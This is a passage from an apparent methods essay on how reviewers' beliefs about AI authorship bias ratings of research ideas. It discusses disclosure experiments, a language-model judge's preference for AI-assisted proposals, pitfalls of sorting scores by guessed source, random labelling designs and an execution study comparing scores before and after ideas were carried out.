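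The participants could not reliably tell the versions apart, but they tended to give higher ratings for clarity, comprehensiveness, engagement and credibility to abstracts they believed were written by humans. When the ratings are grouped by actual source, however, the edited abstracts scored highest, ahead of the human originals, and the fully generated ones scored lowest. If a reader prefers edited prose and also believes that good prose is human, an analysis of guesses alone will make her appear to favor human authorship.

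The labels in this experiment were true, so a human original never carried an AI label. Even so, the random choice between telling and asking makes it possible to estimate *b*. Readers who know the source have a difference in guess rates of 1. If the readers who have to guess have a difference of $H-F$, disclosure changes the gap between AI and human texts by

$$D_{\text{told}} - D_{\text{guess}} = -b\,[1-(H-F)]$$

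When guesses are no better than chance, the change in the gap is −*b*. The estimate assumes that a label and a private suspicion have the same effect. A label may well have a larger effect, because it leaves no doubt about the source and draws attention to it.

Other experiments mostly had similar results. Akpinar and colleagues summarize work by Zhu and colleagues in which readers rated identical texts far more positively with a human label than with an AI label. They also describe a study by Rae in which labels didn't change trust in the quality of the text, but did make its creator seem less qualified. That distinction could matter for research ideas, because a reviewer who thinks less of the author might lower the score for expected success, which depends on someone carrying out the plan, without lowering the score for novelty.

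A study of German theses by Fiedler and Döpke would be more relevant, since it involved academic writing and expert readers. Hazra and colleagues describe it as an experiment in which evaluators favored texts labeled as human even when the label was wrong. Akpinar and colleagues, however, cite it only for how poorly experts and detectors recognized AI text. Because these accounts differ so much, it's safer not to take an estimate of *b* from the study. The trial by Hazra and colleagues can't be used to estimate *b* either, because they disclosed the source only to some of the authors who edited the abstracts.

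A simpler approach is to have people rate a text, tell them that AI contributed to it, and ask for a second rating. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) used this procedure, telling participants after their first rating that a certain percentage of the text was AI-generated or AI-edited. Comparing each reader's two ratings removes the effect of some readers being stricter than others. But readers know exactly what changed between the ratings, and may adjust their scores because they think they are supposed to.

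None of these experiments measured *b* for experts who score research ideas. In the translation study mentioned earlier, *Human or machine?*, texts labeled as AI scored 1.32 points lower out of 15, or about 9% of the maximum. A penalty of 9 points out of 100 in *IdeaTaste* would account for about 4 of the 11 points. This is only a rough illustration, since researchers might care more or less about authorship than readers of translations do, but it suggests that a realistic penalty could affect the result without reversing it.

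### Telling reviewers that every idea is machine-made

The 12 reviewers in *Evolving Idea Graphs with Learnable Edits-and-Commits for Multi-Agent Scientific Ideation* knew that AI had generated every idea, so beliefs about the source can't distort the comparison. Any penalty they gave AI ideas applied equally to all seven systems. In the formula, both guess rates are 1, so the belief term is zero for any value of *b*.

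The new system, EIG, received an average overall score of 4.01 out of 5, against 3.50 for the strongest competitor. Prejudice against AI can't explain this 0.51-point lead, but other biases could. The reviewers were volunteers from the researchers' academic network, and any who knew the project might have recognized its proposals even though the method names were hidden. Clearer writing could also have raised some systems' scores.

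This design leaves out human ideas, and adding some from another study wouldn't help, because reviewers in the two studies would hold different beliefs about what they were reading. If reviewers in this study took half a point off every idea for being machine-made, EIG's 4.01 would be 4.51 without the penalty, but the ranking would be the same.

### Model judges that favor AI-assisted proposals

Replacing human reviewers with a language model removes human prejudice but can introduce a preference for AI-assisted work. Chen, Pradhan and colleagues found signs of this preference in a study of 70 one-page research proposals by student teams (*Beyond Better Ideas*, 2026). Some teams had worked with AI and others only with each other. Human reviewers and GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, scored all the proposals from 1 to 5 on the same form.

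| Average score | Teams with AI | Teams without AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, six ratings | 3.90 | 3.76 | 0.13 |
| Human reviewers, six ratings | 3.61 | 3.61 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4.1, overall quality | 3.94 | 3.76 | 0.18 |
| Human reviewers, overall quality | 3.45 | 3.41 | 0.04 |

GPT-4.1's preference for the AI-assisted proposals was strongest for broad applicability, where it scored them 0.35 points higher, while the human reviewers scored them 0.16 points lower. A model may give more credit than a researcher does for claims that a method will work on many problems, and an AI collaborator may add more such claims.

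The evidence that GPT-4.1 and the human reviewers judge the proposals differently is moderate. The 0.13-point difference between them has a *p*-value of 0.059 when each proposal is one data point, and 0.011 when the six ratings of each proposal are treated as separate data points. The human scores are also imprecise. Their confidence interval for overall quality runs from −0.21 to 0.29, which includes the advantage found in GPT-4.1's scores. The student teams worked on 20 research questions, and only one had proposals of both kinds, so GPT-4.1 might simply have given higher scores than the human reviewers did to proposals on some questions.

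GPT-4.1 wasn't told which teams had used AI, but when asked, it correctly identified the type of team for 67% of the original texts and 60% of a version with unified text. At 67% accuracy, it would guess "AI" about 34 percentage points more often for teams that had used AI than for those that hadn't. Believing that a team had used AI would therefore have to raise its score by about 0.4 points to produce the 0.13-point lead. A presentation effect seems a simpler explanation. The model may score familiar phrasing higher without forming any belief about who wrote it.

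In a comparison of human and AI ideas, this preference would be hard to notice if the model judge otherwise agreed well with people. On average, GPT-4.1's scores were closer to the human panel's average than individual reviewers' scores were. Chen, Pradhan and colleagues therefore recommend checking agreement separately for each condition being compared. For research ideas, this would mean having people score a sample from both sources and testing whether the model scores one source too high.

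### Sorting the scores by guess

Comparing human and AI ideas only among reviews with the same guess is an obvious way to correct for reviewers' beliefs about the source, but it can mislead badly when guesses depend on quality. The rationale is that if AI ideas still score lower when reviewers took both kinds for human work, prejudice can't be the reason. The comparison needs no data beyond the scores and guesses.

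Imagine that belief has no effect at all. Human ideas have an average rating of 50 and AI ideas an average of 40, both with a standard deviation of 20, and reviewers label everything they rated below 45 as AI. Assuming bell curves, these are the averages after sorting:

| Reviewer's guess | Human ideas | AI ideas | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Human" | 62.9 | 59.3 | 3.6 |
| "AI" | 30.7 | 27.1 | 3.6 |

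In this example *b* is zero, but the sorting has selected the best AI ideas for one group and the worst human ideas for the other. As a result, the true gap of 10 points shrinks to 3.6 in both groups. An analyst would wrongly conclude that prejudice had caused most of the gap, and the data would seem to confirm this, because ideas labeled "AI" score 32 points lower than ideas from the same source labeled "human".

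Keeping only the reviews with "unclear" guesses has the same weakness. It selects the texts that are hardest to classify, and it may leave very few reviews. Guesses from separate judges are somewhat better, because a reviewer's own opinion of an idea can't influence them. But these judges can see when an idea is weak, so its quality may still influence their guesses.

### Changing the label or the style

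Random labels avoid this selection because chance determines which label a reviewer sees. If half the ideas from each source are labeled human and half are labeled AI, and reviewers believe the labels, then reviewers' beliefs no longer differ between the sources. The same reviews then give both *b* and a gap between human and AI ideas that belief has not distorted.

If novelty scores vary as much as in the Stanford study, about 100 independent reviews would give an 80% chance of detecting a one-point penalty, and about 400 would give the same chance of detecting a half-point penalty. The Stanford study had enough reviews to detect a penalty of about 0.6 points.

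The main difficulty is that half the labels are false. Reviewers might stop believing them after seeing an obvious AI proposal with a human label, and the estimate of *b* would then be too low. The researchers would also have to deceive the experts and tell them afterwards. Telling a random group the true sources, as Akpinar and colleagues did, avoids the deception but gives up the balance between the two labels.

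Comparing scores for the same idea in two styles can't by itself separate a dislike of the prose from a suspicion that the idea came from AI. Randomly labeling the versions as human or AI would separate the two, since a pure presentation effect should remain when both styles have the same label. That design needs four versions of each idea, and it still can't detect suspicions raised by the idea's proposed method, because the method is the same in all four.

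### Scores after carrying out the ideas

Researchers can also carry out the ideas and see whether they work. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, the follow-up to the Stanford study by Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 43 researchers each carried out one of the original ideas, 19 from humans and 24 from the AI agent. Participants chose their preferred topics, and the organizers randomly assigned each of them a human or AI idea. They had three months and spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a four-page paper. Then 58 experts wrote 181 blind reviews of the results.

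These are the average scores for the same 43 ideas before and after execution, on scales from 1 to 10:

| Measure | Human, before | Human, after | AI, before | AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas lost between 1.0 and 2.0 points on every measure, while the human ideas' scores held steady on every measure except the overall score. The two groups' changes differ significantly on all four measures. After execution, the AI ideas scored lower than the human ideas on all four, but none of these gaps is significant when each idea's reviews are averaged into one score. When each review is treated as a separate data point, the human lead is significant on excitement, effectiveness and overall score, but not on novelty. There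 is therefore stronger evidence that the AI ideas lost their lead than that the human ideas moved ahead.

Executing the ideas also dealt with part of the write-up problem. Human researchers carried out and wrote up randomly assigned ideas from both sources, so any difference in writing skill between the two groups should be due to chance. The quality of the work also seems to have been similar. Reviewers gave the code the same average score for both sources (3.58 out of 5) and found the papers about equally faithful to the original ideas (6.48 out of 10 for human ideas and 6.42 for AI ideas).

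Both the participants who carried out the ideas and the reviewers were blinded, because a belief about the source could affect either group. Participants received anonymous ideas, but those who suspected an AI might still have put in less effort. Participants with AI ideas spent less time on them, 94 hours against 113, although they also reported knowing their topics better. Reviewers saw the paper and the code without the source. The original outline appeared on the review form only after the overall score question, so it is unlikely to have influenced the main scores unless reviewers looked ahead.

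Some cues remained in the finished papers, including titles in the agent's style of naming, such as "Adaptive Semantic Masking" and "Conceptual Pivot Prompting". The review form had no question asking reviewers to guess the source, so there is no way to calculate how much their beliefs about the source differed between human and AI papers.

The formula can still show how strong a prejudice would have to be. Suppose the reviewers knew nothing about the source before execution and were as good at guessing it afterwards as those in *IdeaTaste*. To produce the 1.04-point difference in changes for novelty, they would have to take 2.2 points off every idea they believed to be AI. To produce the 1.83-point difference for effectiveness, they would have to take off 3.9. That seems implausible, especially since the effectiveness score now depended on measured results. One reviewer, for example, justified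 a low overall score by noting that the method barely improved on a basic prompt.

The results probably changed mostly because reviewers had more to judge. Before the ideas were executed, reviewers often assumed that the proposed method would work. Afterwards, they could see weak results, missing comparisons and high computing costs. In six of the AI projects, the participants had replaced a planned human evaluation with an automatic one to save time and money. Reviewers had been excited about one idea partly because native speakers would rate the outputs, and they later criticized the lack of such ratings. The AI ideas' scores still fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores when the researchers excluded these six projects.

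Executing the ideas is by far the most expensive remedy. At $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, each project cost about $2,660 in pay, or roughly $114,000 for all 43, before reviews and computing. Execution also changes what the study measures, because a paper's score reflects the skill of the person who carried out the idea and some luck with the experiments, as well as the idea itself. The organizers had to drop one further project because the idea was too vague to carry out unless the participant invented the method. Dropping it makes sense for comparing results, but a comparison of ideas should count that vagueness as a weakness.

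Scores from before and after execution were also almost unrelated within each source. For overall quality, the correlation was −0.09 among the AI ideas and 0.16 among the human ones. These figures are very uncertain because there were only about 20 ideas on each side. But if the true correlations are near zero, even perfectly blinded reviewers would have had little success predicting which proposals would become good papers.
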